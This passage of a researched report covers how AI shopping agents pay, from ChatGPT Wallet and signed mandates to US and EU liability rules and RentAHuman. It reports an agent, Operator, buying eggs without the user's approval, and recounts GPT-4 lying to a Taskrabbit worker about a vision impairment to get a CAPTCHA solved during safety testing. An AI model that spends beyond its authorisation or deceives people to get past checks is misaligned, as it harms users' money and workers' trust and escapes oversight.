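| Details the user types | Nothing in a takeover mode like Operator's, but the full number if the user types it into the chat | One order, unless the shop saves the card | Stop typing them in, or replace the card if the number leaks |
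| Single-use card | A substitute number, unless separate software fills it in | One charge, up to any limit on the card | Cancel it before the charge |
| Network payment token | At most a substitute number | The token's limit if it has one, otherwise the card's | Cancel the token and keep the real card |
| Balance of its own | Usually the amount left | Whatever the balance holds | Withdraw the money or disconnect the wallet |

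Users who type in their card details for each order keep control of payment until they let a shop save the card. The agent can then use the saved card for the next order.

Single-use cards and network tokens both give the shop a substitute number that it can process like any other card number. A bank or payment company issues a single-use card, which stops working after one charge. A card network such as Visa issues a token and matches it to the real card.

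A thief who copies a token can do less with it than with the real card number, but how much less depends on the token's restrictions. Instant Checkout's token, which was tied to one merchant and amount, also expired quickly and worked only once, according to Crypto News Australia's *OpenAI’s Next Big Bet*. A token without such restrictions protects the card number, but the agent can spend as much with it as with the card.

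An agent can also have its own wallet. In July 2026 the payments company MoonPay announced PayBox, a wallet tool that people can connect to Claude or ChatGPT to book flights or shop on Amazon, as Fortune (2026) reports. If a wallet holds only $100 and can't draw on a card, the agent can't spend more than $100 in total. But the user has to keep topping it up, and the agent can still spend the $100 on the wrong things.

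### A purchase with ChatGPT Wallet

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Wallet with American Express, Mastercard and Visa on 13 November 2026. Park (2026) closely examines OpenAI's terms, help page and demonstration video in *OpenAI, 에이전트가 실제 카드번호 없이 결제하는 ChatGPT Wallet 출시*, a post on a Korean AI developers' forum.

The user first adds a card, which they need to do only once. They enter the number, expiry date and security code in a secure form outside the chat. A payment company receives these details, and OpenAI gets a tokenised version of the card and a few details such as the last four digits. The card's issuer may ask the user for a code or for approval in the bank's app.

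In the video, the user asks a dot called Rufus for a gift, with a budget of about $100. The dot suggests a herb gift set that costs $59.97 before tax. Once the user agrees, the dot sends an approval request for a total of $66.30.

The approval screen shows the merchant, the items, the total, the chosen card, the delivery details and the terms of any recurring payment. The user presses "Approve" and then passes a face or fingerprint check. If the device can't run this check, the user follows a link or scans a QR code and approves on a phone logged in to the same account. This is a clear improvement on Apple's old password prompt for in-app purchases, which didn't show parents the price.

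Under OpenAI's terms, the approval covers only what the screen showed, and the dot must ask again if something important changes before payment. The user in the video mentioned a $100 budget but approved only a herb set for $66.30. If that set sold out and the dot found another for $90, it would need to ask for a new approval, even though the price was within the budget.

After the approval, the card network issues a token with its own number, security code and expiry date. The dot enters these at the shop's ordinary checkout instead of the user's real card details. Perez reports in *ChatGPT’s new Wallet lets AI agents shop and check out for you* that the dot also gives the merchant the shipping address and contact information. The terms limit what the user has agreed to, but they are a technical limit only if the network or bank declines charges outside them.

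Each approval creates a record of what the user authorised the agent to buy. The record should make it easy to establish whether the user agreed to a $66.30 order, but it helps less if they approved the wrong thing. Myle's *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Wallet for AI Agent Payments* lists wrong quantities and unintended substitutions among the problems that remain.

In its last message in the video, the dot warns that the receipt may show different final digits from the user's card because the dot paid with a virtual card. The charge still goes to the card the user chose, but someone who searches a shop's order history by that card's number may not find the order.

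At launch, OpenAI restricted Wallet to Pro subscribers in the United States, and it worked only in conversations with dots, not in ordinary ChatGPT chats. Users must be at least 18 and have a US billing address and an eligible US-issued card, Asianet Newsable reports. Wallet doesn't accept debit cards or virtual cards, so a cautious user can't add a virtual card with, say, a $50 limit as a safeguard.

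OpenAI plans to let users approve purchases in advance by amount, category or period. The Paypers reports that this version would add safeguards based on biometric checks and the authorisation records. These rules will need precise definitions. For example, a user who allows $40 a week might get a $40 order on Sunday and another on Monday if the week resets between them.

Limits by category are even harder to enforce, because card networks classify merchants by type and an ordinary card payment doesn't usually list each item. If the network enforced a "groceries" rule by the type of shop, the agent could still buy a blender at a supermarket. The software would need access to the contents of the cart to block that purchase.

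### Muse's card and the card networks' programmes

Meta's Muse shops with a single-use card generated by Link, a Stripe payment service, according to Engadget's *Amazon bars Meta's Muse AI from shopping on its site*. Because the card number stops working after the purchase, the user is protected if the shop leaks it. A single-use card doesn't prevent an unapproved purchase, though, since an unwanted Airbnb booking may take only one charge. To prevent that, Link would have to issue the card only after the user approves the purchase.

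Wallet's similarity to Muse also casts doubt on OpenAI's claim that Wallet was first. *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) calls it the first wallet that both lets agents pay without access to the user's card details and requires a security check for every purchase. Muse came out two months earlier, and Meta says it can't see payment methods. Engadget describes Wallet's check on each purchase as similar to Muse's. The two checks may differ in ways that justify OpenAI's claim, but Myle notes that nobody has independently verified it.

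In June 2026, Visa announced that it would bring Visa Intelligent Commerce, a set of payment tools for companies that build agents, to OpenAI's products. Users would be able to set spending caps, restrict the agent to certain merchants and require approvals, while Visa would handle fraud detection, chargebacks and refunds, according to Axios' *Visa plugs OpenAI into payments infrastructure* (2026). The aim was for agents eventually to pay without users having to check out manually each time. When Wallet arrived five months later, it offered only the approvals, and OpenAI still listed spending limits as a future feature.

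Visa is also changing its tokens and the purchase data it captures, Fortune reports. Its product chief, Jack Forestell, said the changes were meant to prevent cases where the customer's intent and the merchant's processing were both fine, but "something happened in the middle that caused a problem". A card payment normally carries an amount and a merchant, which isn't enough to show that an agent misread "large" as "medium". Visa would also need data on what the customer asked for.

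Mastercard's Agent Pay combines tokens with a register of agents, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Puts Etsy and Shopify Inside ChatGPT’s Shopping Cart*. Registration helps Mastercard identify the agent that started a payment. The register is mainly a defence against impostors, because a registered agent can still buy something nobody asked for. Mastercard has also announced agents that buy services for businesses. In its example, a coffee shop has an agent set up an advertising campaign, according to WCCB Charlotte's *Visa plugs its payment network into ChatGPT*.

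These programmes overlap. Wallet uses tokens from the card networks, and a single agent could combine a registered identity, a restricted token and a per-purchase approval. A shopper mainly needs at least one of the companies involved to refuse any charge that breaks the shopper's rules.

### What a signed mandate proves

Google's Agent Payments Protocol authorises payments with mandates, which are signed digital documents that state what the agent may do. A mandate might allow "one grocery order from this shop, up to $40, before Friday". Crypto News Australia says the protocol has more than 60 partners.

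The signature is cryptographic. For example, the user's device can hold a secret key and use it to calculate a signature from the exact text of the mandate. Anyone with the corresponding public key can check that the signature matches the text. If someone later changes "$40" to "$400", the check fails.

A valid signature on a mandate proves that someone who controlled the key signed the text and that nobody has altered it since. This is better evidence than a log that only the agent's developer keeps, because the developer could edit the log and may be involved in the dispute. A bank or shop can check a signed mandate without trusting the developer.

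The signature doesn't prove that the user read the mandate, or even that the user was the person holding the phone. It also doesn't define vague words, so an $11 carton of duck eggs may comply with a mandate that allows "eggs". A mandate for a finished cart is harder to dispute than one signed in advance, because it can name the carton and its price. Neither kind shows whether the eggs arrived, or who should pay if the agent made a mistake.

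A mandate limits spending only if the shop, the payment company or the bank checks each charge against it and declines any that don't match.

### A $40 grocery limit and a $42 bill

Suppose a user lets an agent spend up to $40 on groceries. The agent orders $28 of food, and $6 in fees and a $4 tip bring the total to $38. The $5 eggs have sold out, so the picker replaces them with a $9 organic carton, which raises the bill to $42 and puts it over the limit.

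| Design | What happens to the $42 bill | Stops or records the overspend |
|---|---|---|
| Card saved at the shop | The bank approves it if the card has enough credit | Records it on the statement |
| Single-use card or token with a $40 maximum | The issuer or network declines a single $42 charge | Stops it |
| $40 balance with no card behind it | The money runs out | Stops it |
| ChatGPT Wallet, after approval of $38 | The dot must ask again if the price changes before payment | Stops it before payment, but may only record a later increase |
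| Signed mandate for up to $40 | It goes through unless someone checks the mandate and refuses | Records the limit, and stops the charge only if someone enforces it |
| $40 rule in the agent's instructions | The agent may miss it, or the shop may raise the bill after the agent has finished | Neither, reliably |

Grocery orders are awkward for Wallet because the picker usually discovers that an item is out of stock after the customer has checked out. If a substitute costs $4 more, whether the shop can collect the difference later depends on how the card network has restricted the payment token and on what the shop's terms allow.

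Tips cause a similar problem. If the shop charges $38 for the food and fees and later charges the $4 tip separately, a $40 cap on individual charges allows both, but a $40 cap on the whole order blocks the second. A single-use card also blocks the second charge, but then the courier loses the tip. Some merchants can also collect more than the bank first authorised, to allow for tips, so the final charge may exceed a cap that the bank checks only at authorisation.

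The user may not consider $42 an overspend. If they meant $40 for groceries and delivery, excluding the tip, the total is $38, which is within the limit. The software should ask whether to include the tip when it sets the limit.

Blocking the charge to save $2 might also cancel a whole order that the picker has already packed. A substitution rule works better here. If the user asks for a refund on anything out of stock, the bill falls to $33 and stays under the limit. The rule also prevents replacements at the same price, which a spending limit can't catch.

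### Why a budget isn't consent to every choice

A spending limit leaves more choices to the agent as the purchase gets larger. PYMNTS gives the example of someone who tells an agent to book a holiday for under $3,000. The agent can pick the airline, accept a non-refundable fare, add travel insurance and split the trip across several charges without asking again. The traveller has approved a total, but may care much more about being able to cancel.

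Splitting the trip into several purchases can also get around a poorly designed limit. A cap of $1,000 per purchase would allow four charges of $900, for a total of $3,600.

According to PYMNTS, retailers such as Target already treat an agent's choices as the customer's own. A traveller who objects to insurance an agent bought therefore needs to show that the agent chose it alone, but often there is no record of who made which decision.

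One attempt to create such a record is the Legal Context Protocol. According to PYMNTS, it logs the merchant's terms alongside the agent's acceptance of them, and a person has to approve any high-value or unfamiliar purchase before it goes ahead. The American Arbitration Association, which settles disputes outside court, launched the protocol in June 2026 with the technology company Integra Ledger. Google, IBM and the furniture retailer Wayfair are among the founding contributors.

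The American Arbitration Association's *AAA® and Industry Leaders Launch Legal Protocol for Agentic Commerce* (2026) describes a new legal protocol that adds to existing payment systems. Payment protocols cover what the buyer paid, and identity systems cover who acted. The legal protocol adds the terms of the deal, the law that governs it and how disputes are settled.

For the holiday booking, the record might show that the airline's terms ruled out refunds, that the agent accepted them and that no person gave approval. Without the record, the traveller would have only a charge on a card statement and their memory of what they asked for. But the record wouldn't settle whether "under $3,000" gave the agent permission to accept a non-refundable fare. The airline could argue that a tight budget implied the cheapest ticket.

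Whether the agent pauses for approval also depends on what counts as high-value or unfamiliar. A $20 insurance policy from a well-known airline might count as neither, and so might an extra $4 for eggs at the user's usual grocer. A better trigger in these cases would be the terms of the purchase, such as a recurring charge or a nonrefundable payment.

The protocol should be technically easy to adopt, since any organisation with a web server can use it and it needs no blockchain. But its launch statement focuses on purchases between businesses, and the founding contributors include no card network and neither OpenAI nor Meta, so shoppers may not benefit for some time. Shoppers who do use it may have a new reason for caution, because the terms an agent accepts can include how to resolve disputes. Someone who approved only a holiday budget hasn't clearly agreed to arbitration instead of court.

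## Who bears the cost of a wrong order

When an agent's order goes wrong, the customer, the shop, the card issuer or the agent's maker bears the loss. US law is fairly clear about who pays when a thief places the order or the shop sends the wrong goods, but much less clear when the agent makes the mistake. In that case, the customer is likely to pay unless the shop accepts a return.

| What went wrong | Who probably pays in the US | How settled this is |
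|---|---|---|
| A stranger got into the account and used the agent | The card issuer or the shop | Largely settled for credit cards |
| The agent bought without approval | The user, unless the shop or the agent's maker gives a refund | Unsettled |
| The agent misread a request the user had approved | The user, unless the shop takes the goods back | Fairly clear between user and bank, unsettled between user and agent maker |
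| The shop sent the wrong goods | The shop | Settled |

A card issuer that refunds a customer can often recover the money from the shop through a chargeback, so the shop may pay even when the customer deals only with the issuer.

### Credit cards and apparent authority

Regulation Z, the federal rule on credit cards, limits a cardholder's liability for unauthorised use to $50. For most online fraud, where the thief has only the card details, the limit is zero. A use is unauthorised if someone other than the cardholder made it without "actual, implied, or apparent authority" and the cardholder got no benefit from it. An order is clearly unauthorised if a stranger breaks into a ChatGPT account and has eggs delivered to another address.

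An agent that buys without asking is a harder case because of apparent authority, which exists when the cardholder's own conduct leads a shop to reasonably believe that someone may act for the cardholder. Limits the cardholder set privately don't count if the shop had no reason to know about them.

In *Towers World Airways v. PHH Aviation Systems* (1991), a company let a pilot use its card to buy fuel for its executives' flights. He also charged about $89,000 in fuel for chartered flights, which the company had not allowed. A federal appeals court held the company liable because the fuel sellers had no reason to distinguish the two kinds of purchase. A user who logs an agent in to a grocery account with a saved card is in a similar position, because the grocer can't see whether the user told the agent only to compare prices.

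The comparison isn't perfect, because a shop that thinks the customer is clicking has no belief about an agent's authority. The user could also argue that the company running the agent used the card without permission. But in a case under a hacking law, the Ninth Circuit called Comet's agent a tool and not a person. If a court took the same view under Regulation Z, the purchase might count as the cardholder's own.

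It is harder to determine who bears the cost when a third party deceives the agent. Bretton Auerbach, a start-up founder, told CBS News that an agent might paste a card number into a phishing site. If a thief then uses the number elsewhere, that is ordinary card fraud. If the agent itself pays a fake shop, the issuer may consider the payment authorised, and the customer would have to claim that the goods never arrived.

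Regulation Z has a separate procedure for such claims. A "billing error" includes a charge for goods that the customer didn't accept or that the shop didn't deliver as agreed, such as the wrong item or quantity. The customer has to write to the issuer within 60 days of the first statement showing the charge, and can withhold the disputed amount while the issuer investigates. This covers a shop's mistake, but not an agent that ordered medium eggs by mistake, because the shop delivered what the agent ordered.

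### Why debit cards are riskier

Under Regulation E, which covers debit cards, only actual authority counts, so it shouldn't matter whether the payer appeared to the shop to have permission. But a payment isn't unauthorised if the customer gave the payer the card or another means of access to the account. The official commentary applies this exception even when the payer exceeds the customer's limits, until the customer tells the bank that this person may no longer make payments.

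If someone lends a flatmate a debit card to buy milk and the flatmate buys a television, the bank doesn't have to refund the television. The same may well apply when a user gives an agent a debit card, although this rule also refers to a "person", which may not include an agent. Disconnecting the agent doesn't necessarily notify the bank, so it is safer to tell the bank as well.

Customers whose debit card is lost or stolen can lose up to $50 if they report it within two business days of finding out, and up to $500 if they take longer. They can lose more if they take over 60 days to report fraudulent payments shown on a statement. When they dispute a payment, the money has already left their account, whereas a credit card customer is disputing a bill. Regulation E's error procedure doesn't cover receiving the wrong goods, so a customer who gets them depends on the shop and the card network's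 rules.

A bank or shop may also define authorisation in its own way. Under Target's debit card agreement, a customer can authorise a purchase without typing the card's PIN, for example by using a separate PIN to open a mobile wallet. So a purchase made without the card's PIN isn't proof that the customer didn't agree to it.

These rules make it harder to choose how an agent should pay. Aaron Painter, who runs the identity-verification company Nametag, recommends in Kiplinger giving the agent a separate checking account with a limited balance. The FTC recommends credit cards for online shopping because of their protections, according to ConsumerAffairs. A small balance caps the loss if the account can't be overdrawn, but the user may struggle to recover any of the money. That is reasonable for groceries, but a credit card is safer for a $900 flight.

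### When two programs make a contract

Card rules determine whether the customer can reverse a payment, but whether the customer owes the shop money at all is a question of contract law. Every state except New York has adopted some form of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a model law from 1999. The act defines an electronic agent as a program that starts or answers transactions without a person reviewing each step.

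Under section 14 of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, two electronic agents can form a contract even if no person knew what the agents were doing or read the terms. An AI agent and a grocer's checkout software can therefore make a binding deal while the user is asleep. The drafters' comments compare the program to a tool whose user is responsible for the results. The drafters also foresaw that programs might one day act autonomously, and expected courts to adapt the definition of an electronic agent.

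Under Section 10, an individual who makes a mistake, such as typing 10 cartons instead of one, can cancel the order if the shop's software gave them no chance to prevent or correct the error. They must tell the shop promptly, follow reasonable instructions for returning the goods, and not have used or benefited from them. A shop can't remove this right in its terms.

The provision covers errors an individual makes when dealing with someone else's program, but when a shopping agent mistakenly orders 10 cartons, the error comes from the customer's own program. A court might accept that a person can make an error through a tool. Most shops would still have a defence, because their checkout shows the order before it is submitted, which gives the agent a chance to correct the mistake even if the user doesn't get one.

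Another part of section 10 may become more useful. If two parties agree on a security procedure for detecting errors and one skips it, the other can cancel an order that the procedure would have caught. For example, if a shop agreed to check each cart against a signed mandate but accepted a $90 order under a mandate with a $40 limit, the customer would have a good argument for cancelling.

Ordinary contract law can also release the customer from an order if the shop knew or should have known it was a mistake. A household order for 400 cartons might qualify, but one for medium eggs would not. Stern and Greenwood, in *From Fine Print to Machine Code*, also warn that an assistant's mistake could bind both the customer and the assistant's developer to a bad deal.

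### Withdrawal rights in Europe

European shoppers can undo many wrong orders without proving whose mistake it was. The EU's Consumer Rights Directive lets them cancel most online purchases within 14 days of receiving the goods, without giving a reason. The UK has the same period. The shop refunds the price and standard delivery, though it can usually make the customer pay for the return and keep any surcharge for express delivery. US federal law gives online shoppers no general right like this, so Americans depend on the shop's returns policy.

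The right of withdrawal would let a buyer return an unwanted television. It excludes food that spoils quickly and accommodation for fixed dates, so it wouldn't have covered a carton of eggs or Muse's non-refundable Airbnb booking.

European payment law also protects the customer somewhat better. A bank must normally refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day, and a record that someone used the card isn't necessarily enough to prove the customer's consent. These rules help most when an agent pays without asking for approval, because a customer who approved the wrong item did consent to the payment.

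Section 75 also protects British credit card users by making the card company jointly liable with the seller when an item costs more than £100. But Which?, the UK consumer organisation, warns that it is not yet known whether Section 75 or chargeback would apply to purchases made within an AI platform or after an AI recommendation. It is also unclear who is responsible if an agent directs a shopper to a fraudulent shop. *AI shopping agents*, an analysis by the law firm CMS, suggests that UK consumer law may need updating sooner than expected.

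### What Target and Best Buy require

Target's *Terms & Conditions*, updated on 22 March 2026, allow only agents that both the customer and Target have approved. Such an agent may sign in to the customer's account, fill a cart, place orders and start returns. Whatever it does within the permissions the customer approved counts as authorised by the customer.

A later, broader sentence makes purchases by an authorised agent "transactions authorized by you", without mentioning the limits on the agent's permissions. If an agent with a $50 limit spent $80, the customer could rely on the first passage and Target on the second. Target also promises to consider the permissions in force at the time, other evidence of authorisation and the law, so the customer would have some grounds to dispute the charge. The customer must promptly report suspicious orders to both Target and the agent.

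A customer who accepts Target's terms gives the agent some authority, which makes it harder to persuade a card issuer that the agent had none. The terms don't change the customer's rights against the issuer under Regulation Z.

A customer whose AI agent orders the wrong item from Target has to notice the mistake and send the item back, but doesn't necessarily lose the money. Target has said that purchases made through Google's Gemini remain eligible for returns and exchanges under its standard policy, as Thubron reports in *Target puts customers on the hook for AI shopping assistant errors*. Thubron concludes that customers will have to pay even if the agent orders the wrong items, which is too pessimistic for most goods because they can be returned.

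Target may have written these terms because the payment systems left some commercial terms unsettled. In *Agentic Protocol Fragility*, Massar quotes another commentator, Noyes, who finds current protocols strong on technology but "dangerously low on commercial terms". A large retailer can set the missing terms itself and has little reason to choose ones that cost it money.

Best Buy's terms, dated 25 September 2026, require customers to make sure that their agents identify themselves, follow Best Buy's guidelines and don't imitate humans or get around CAPTCHAs, according to ConductAtlas' *Prohibition on automated navigation tools*. This makes customers responsible for the agent's conduct on the site, which is narrower than Target's rule that an agent's purchases count as the customer's own. Few customers could check whether an agent identifies itself in its requests to a server.

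Best Buy also tightened its arbitration procedure. Customers must personally sign a notice of dispute and include documents such as receipts and details of their dealings with the company, which is a lot of work for a small purchase like a $30 cable.

### American Express's cover and Stripe's terms

On 14 April 2026, American Express announced protection against erroneous purchases by registered agents (Fortune, 2026). It would cover a kind of mistake that card law handles badly, where the customer authorised an agent but got the wrong thing.

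American Express' *The next generation of commerce* lists the conditions for claiming back the cost of an agent's wrong order. The customer needs a US credit card issued by American Express, and the agent must be registered and use the company's developer tools. The agent must also send American Express a record, authenticated by the customer, of what the customer wanted. If the purchase doesn't match that record, the customer first tries to return it, and can then claim the full amount plus other reasonable charges caused by the error.

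American Express may reject a claim when the customer's request was subjective, such as asking for the "best" hotel or a "really nice" one. A claim based on a specific request, such as "a dozen large eggs for no more than $15 including delivery", would be much easier to enforce. The policy therefore doesn't cover many vague requests, which agents often get wrong.

The same document describes the cover as a future benefit, with full terms still to come and the specification for registering agents unfinished. Kiplinger nevertheless calls American Express the only credit card provider currently offering protection against incorrect AI purchases. Before relying on the cover, a customer should check that it has started and that their agent is registered.

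Stripe runs Link, the service that supplies Muse's single-use cards. Under its *Consumer Terms of Service*, Stripe generally won't intervene in a dispute between a customer and a shop, though it may have more responsibility for digital goods labelled "Sold through Link". Customers keep any right they have to dispute the charge with their card company, because using Stripe's services doesn't change that relationship, but none of these provisions is a general promise to pay for an agent's mistakes.

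Mastercard raises the same problem, using the example of an order of blue briefs that has to be returned. It asks whether the retailer, the agent's developer or the user should pay, and says it is working on standards with partners, including AI platforms.

### The banks' warnings

In September 2026, NatWest, Bank of America and other lenders called for stronger safeguards on AI shopping. According to ConsumerAffairs' summary of a Reuters report, the banks think the technology is moving faster than industry standards and consumer protections. They worry that agents will ask for card details and type them into websites, or steer shoppers towards payment methods with weaker protection. Customers may also not know whom to contact when a purchase goes wrong.

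The banks asked for clearer disclosure when AI takes part in a transaction, more transparency about how agents make decisions, and better protection of customer information. Disclosure would help them investigate, since an issuer can't tell from an ordinary card payment whether a person or an agent made it. But it wouldn't determine who should pay. The banks have an interest in these changes because they handle the complaints, sometimes bear the losses, and lose business when shoppers move to other payment methods.

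Painter told Kiplinger that banks consider users responsible for a purchase once they have authorised an AI to act. He calls this "the new refund trap". His company sells identity checks, which would stop a hacker from using someone's agent but not prevent the real user's agent from buying the wrong eggs.

### The $31 eggs under these rules

Operator placed a $31.43 egg order for Geoffrey Fowler without his approval. If a thief had hacked his account and had the eggs delivered elsewhere, Fowler could have disputed the whole charge and should have paid nothing.

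The actual purchase is much harder to dispute. He had logged Operator in to an account with a saved card, which supports a finding of apparent authority. He also received the eggs, so the issuer could argue that he benefited. Refusing the delivery would have put him in a better position than eating them. His strongest argument for a refund was against OpenAI, which admitted to a newspaper that Operator had made a mistake, but that admission doesn't by itself create a legal duty to pay.

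Suppose Operator had asked, and Fowler had approved the $19.68 total it later reported. If Instacart's checkout showed the correct price, the $11.75 difference would be the agent's error. The card rules would give Fowler little help, because Instacart would have charged the price it showed. American Express's cover would suit this case well, provided that the agent was registered and had sent the approved amount. It would suit the original request for the "cheapest" eggs less well, because someone would have to establish which shops to compare and whether fees count.

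If the picker had delivered six eggs instead of 12, Instacart or the shop should have corrected the mistake, and Fowler could have reported a billing error if they refused. Regulation Z sets no minimum amount for billing errors. It also lets customers raise other complaints about a purchase against the card issuer, but generally only for purchases over $50 made in their home state or within 100 miles of home, so the egg order was too small to qualify.

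### What to keep for a dispute

A user in any of these disputes has to show what the agent could do, what it did and what arrived. The useful records are:

- The original request and any later messages, including "don't buy anything yet".
- The approval screen, with the items, total, seller and time. If the agent never asked, the full conversation helps to show that.
- The spending limits and permissions in force that day. A screenshot is safer than relying on the settings page, which shows only the current ones.
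- The receipt, the returns policy, messages from the shop and a photo of what arrived.

ConsumerAffairs advises users to describe accurately what they authorised and what the agent did. If a user reports a misread request as fraud in the hope of a faster refund, the agent's log could contradict the claim. The user should also stop the agent's access and contact the shop straight away, since cancelling an order before dispatch is easier than winning a dispute. If that fails, a written complaint to the card issuer within the 60-day deadline preserves the user's right to dispute the charge.

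### Who should pay?

The case for making users pay is that they choose the agent, write the request and set the limits. If someone else covered every mistake, users would be careless with requests, and some would blame the agent for purchases they regretted. This argument is persuasive when the user approves a clear summary that shows the wrong item, but weak when the agent never asked for approval, because the user had no chance to prevent the purchase.

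Agent makers can do the most to reduce such mistakes because they train the model, design the approval step and see the same failure across thousands of customers. If they paid for missed approvals, they would also have a financial reason to prevent them. Meta's terms instead make users responsible for what Muse does.

Covering wrong orders need not be prohibitively expensive for an agent's maker. If one order in 100 goes wrong and costs $30 to put right, paying every claim would cost the maker an average of 30 cents per order, or about $1.30 a month for a customer who orders groceries weekly. At the same error rate, covering the full price of $3,000 holidays would cost an average of $30 per booking, so the maker would probably want to cap payouts or charge an insurance fee.

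Shops profit from the sale and can often resell a returned item, so they are well placed to cover the cost of small mistakes. But a grocer that delivers exactly what an agent ordered has done nothing wrong, and can't resell eggs that have left the shop. If shops had to pay for every agent's errors, they would have another reason to block agents.

Card issuers already have staff and procedures for disputes, and they can spread losses over many customers. But they can't tell whether an agent misunderstood its user unless someone sends them what the user asked for. American Express's plan requires a record of that request before it covers an error. Issuers that covered errors without such records would have to take the customer's word for what happened, and people who never use agents would help pay for the errors of those who do.

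By default, the agent maker should pay when its agent buys without a required approval or departs from a clear, recorded request. The user should pay for choices they approved after seeing an accurate summary, and the shop should pay for its own delivery mistakes. The card issuer could refund the customer first and then recover the money from whichever company was at fault, so that the customer doesn't have to sue an AI company over a $31 grocery order.

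## Agents that pay people for errands and physical tasks

Store products come with a description, a price and a returns policy, but an agent that hires a person must itself describe the task, choose a worker, agree on a price, check the result and release the payment. Several websites now offer to let agents do all of this. On the largest one, people rather than agents seem to have posted most of the tasks, and there is little evidence that many workers have earned anything.

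### GPT-4 and the Taskrabbit worker

The best-known case of an AI model recruiting a person predates these websites. Before OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, the non-profit Alignment Research Center tested whether an early version could acquire resources on its own. OpenAI's safety report on GPT-4 describes how the model messaged a worker on Taskrabbit, a gig marketplace for odd jobs, to get a CAPTCHA solved. The worker asked, half joking, if it was a robot. The testers had prompted the model to write out its reasoning, and it wrote that it should hide what it was and make up an excuse. It told the worker it had a vision impairment, and the worker solved the CAPTCHA.

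The model wrote the messages and came up with the lie, but the testers suggested Taskrabbit. The model couldn't use a browser, so a researcher carried out its written commands, such as opening a page or typing into a box. The episode is good evidence that GPT-4 could deceive a worker to finish a task, but much weaker evidence that it could have found and hired one by itself. The worker did the job at a keyboard, so the test involved no physical errand.

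### Collecting a parcel, step by step

RentAHuman, which the software engineer Alexander Liteplo launched in February 2026, lets agents connect directly instead of through the researcher at the browser. The Decoder's *A new platform lets AI agents pay humans* quotes one of its first requests: "I need someone to pick up a registered package from the USPS office downtown". Gadget Review's *Rent-a-Human* describes what is probably the same errand, picking up a parcel in San Francisco for $40.

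The first difficulty is that the description doesn't give the addressee, the tracking number or the delivery address. A shop's checkout would reject an order with no address, but an agent can post a vague errand. A post office may also refuse to hand registered mail to a stranger without written permission.

The agent can then search profiles by skill, location and hourly rate and message someone directly, or it can post the task as a "bounty" and wait for applications. Thirty people applied for the parcel errand. Profiles list people's rates and self-reported locations, but the agent can't tell from them whether someone will turn up.

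The price of an errand is harder to judge than the price of groceries, because $40 may be generous for someone around the corner but too little for someone who has to cross the city and queue. On RentAHuman, workers list hourly rates and clients set a budget for each task, so either side can make the first offer.

To check the result, the agent has to ask for proof. A photo can show that the worker has a parcel, but it may be the wrong one. The post office's tracking record is better evidence because the worker can't edit it, but it doesn't show that the parcel reached the client.

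According to RentAHuman's *Hire humans for any task*, the site holds the payment in escrow until the client has reviewed the proof and approved the work. Built In's *At RentAHuman, AI Is the Boss and Humans Are 'Meatworkers'* describes agents paying from their own digital wallets. Escrow protects a worker against a client who has no money, but much less against a client or agent that wrongly rejects the proof or never looks at it.

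Two days after the parcel request appeared, nobody had completed it, Gadget Review reports. With 30 applicants, a shortage of workers wasn't the problem.

### Registered workers, posted tasks and paid work

RentAHuman's most prominent figure is its number of registered people, which measures interest in being hired. Two studies looked at the tasks. For *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, Mehta and Deshkumar (2026) downloaded all 303 publicly visible tasks on 20 February. For *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings*, YeckehZaare (2026) collected 981 listings on 31 May, all but one from RentAHuman, and kept 779 after removing adverts and other posts that contained no task.

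| Date in 2026 | Registered people, according to the site | Tasks | Evidence of finished work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 February | 539,000 | 303, with places for 12,049 workers | 37 with the status "completed", of which 2 record a worker |
| 31 May | No figure in the study | 779 | 404 cancelled; payments not visible |
| Undated (site's home page) | More than 787,000 | No total on the home page | No total on the home page |

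On the day Mehta and Deshkumar collected their data, RentAHuman's home page listed 12,049 "total bounties", exactly the number of places for workers in the 303 tasks. The site apparently counted a request for 500 people to follow a social media account as 500 bounties. The roughly 11,000 bounties cited in news reports earlier that month were probably places too, so there were far fewer separate tasks than readers would have thought.

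Most of those places had not been filled. Mehta and Deshkumar give different totals in their text and tables, but even the most favourable combination gives fewer than one filled place per 100 applications. Many of the tasks were still open, so some applicants may have got work later.

The 35 "completed" tasks with no worker on record are hard to interpret. Mehta and Deshkumar suspect that clients collected the work during the application stage and then closed the task without hiring anyone. Some probably did, but a client who gave up or paid someone outside the site could leave the same record. YeckehZaare is careful not to treat the 404 cancellations as rejected work.

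Liteplo claims $20,000 in monthly recurring revenue within two weeks of launch, according to *RentAHuman*, a profile on the website of the start-up investor Y Combinator. Recurring revenue usually comes from subscriptions, so it doesn't show how many errands were completed. No independent count of paid tasks seems to exist.

### How many clients were people?

Mehta and Deshkumar could tell how each task reached RentAHuman because the site gives every account an identifier that depends on how it connects. Of the 303 tasks, 204 (67%) came through the ordinary website, the way a person would post one. The site's programming interface accounted for 52, and the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting AI models to outside tools, accounted for 47.

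These 99 tasks are the most likely to have been posted by agents. One account posted 20 of them under three names, "User", "Claude" and "AnalogLabor", typically 28 seconds apart. This pattern shows that the posting was automated, but a person with a simple script could have done the same. Some of the other 204 tasks may also have come from agents that clicked through the website.

By May, 676 of YeckehZaare's 779 tasks (87%) had a label identifying the client as human, and 72 (9%) had one identifying an agent or bot. One display name accounted for half of those 72. Users or the platform assign the labels, which had been nearly useless in February, when 300 of the 303 tasks were labeled "human", including all 99 that came through software. People therefore posted perhaps two-thirds of the tasks in February and quite possibly more in May, but both estimates are uncertain.

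Workers can't rely on the label either to tell whether a client is software. They are in much the same position as the worker who asked GPT-4, except that they see a label instead of being told a lie.

Some workers instead had a human client who was posing as an agent, or whose agent did little. The most famous agent to hire people was Memeothy, a bot reputed to have founded a religion. The German newspaper Die Zeit spoke to three people who had publicly claimed that Memeothy hired them. All three had contacted the bot themselves and made their deals in private messages on X, according to a summary by Artificial Studio (2026), a software company.

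An agent on RentAHuman usually works for a business or developer who connected it, as JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026) points out. A worker who isn't paid has to find out who that is, since the agent can't owe anyone wages.

### What the workers say

Reece Rogers, a reporter for WIRED, spent two days on RentAHuman and earned nothing. He asked for $20 an hour, then $5, and no agent contacted him. The site prompted him to connect a cryptocurrency wallet, and his attempts to add a bank account kept failing, according to ITC.ua's *Журналіст два дні працював на ШІ з платформи RentAHuman*.

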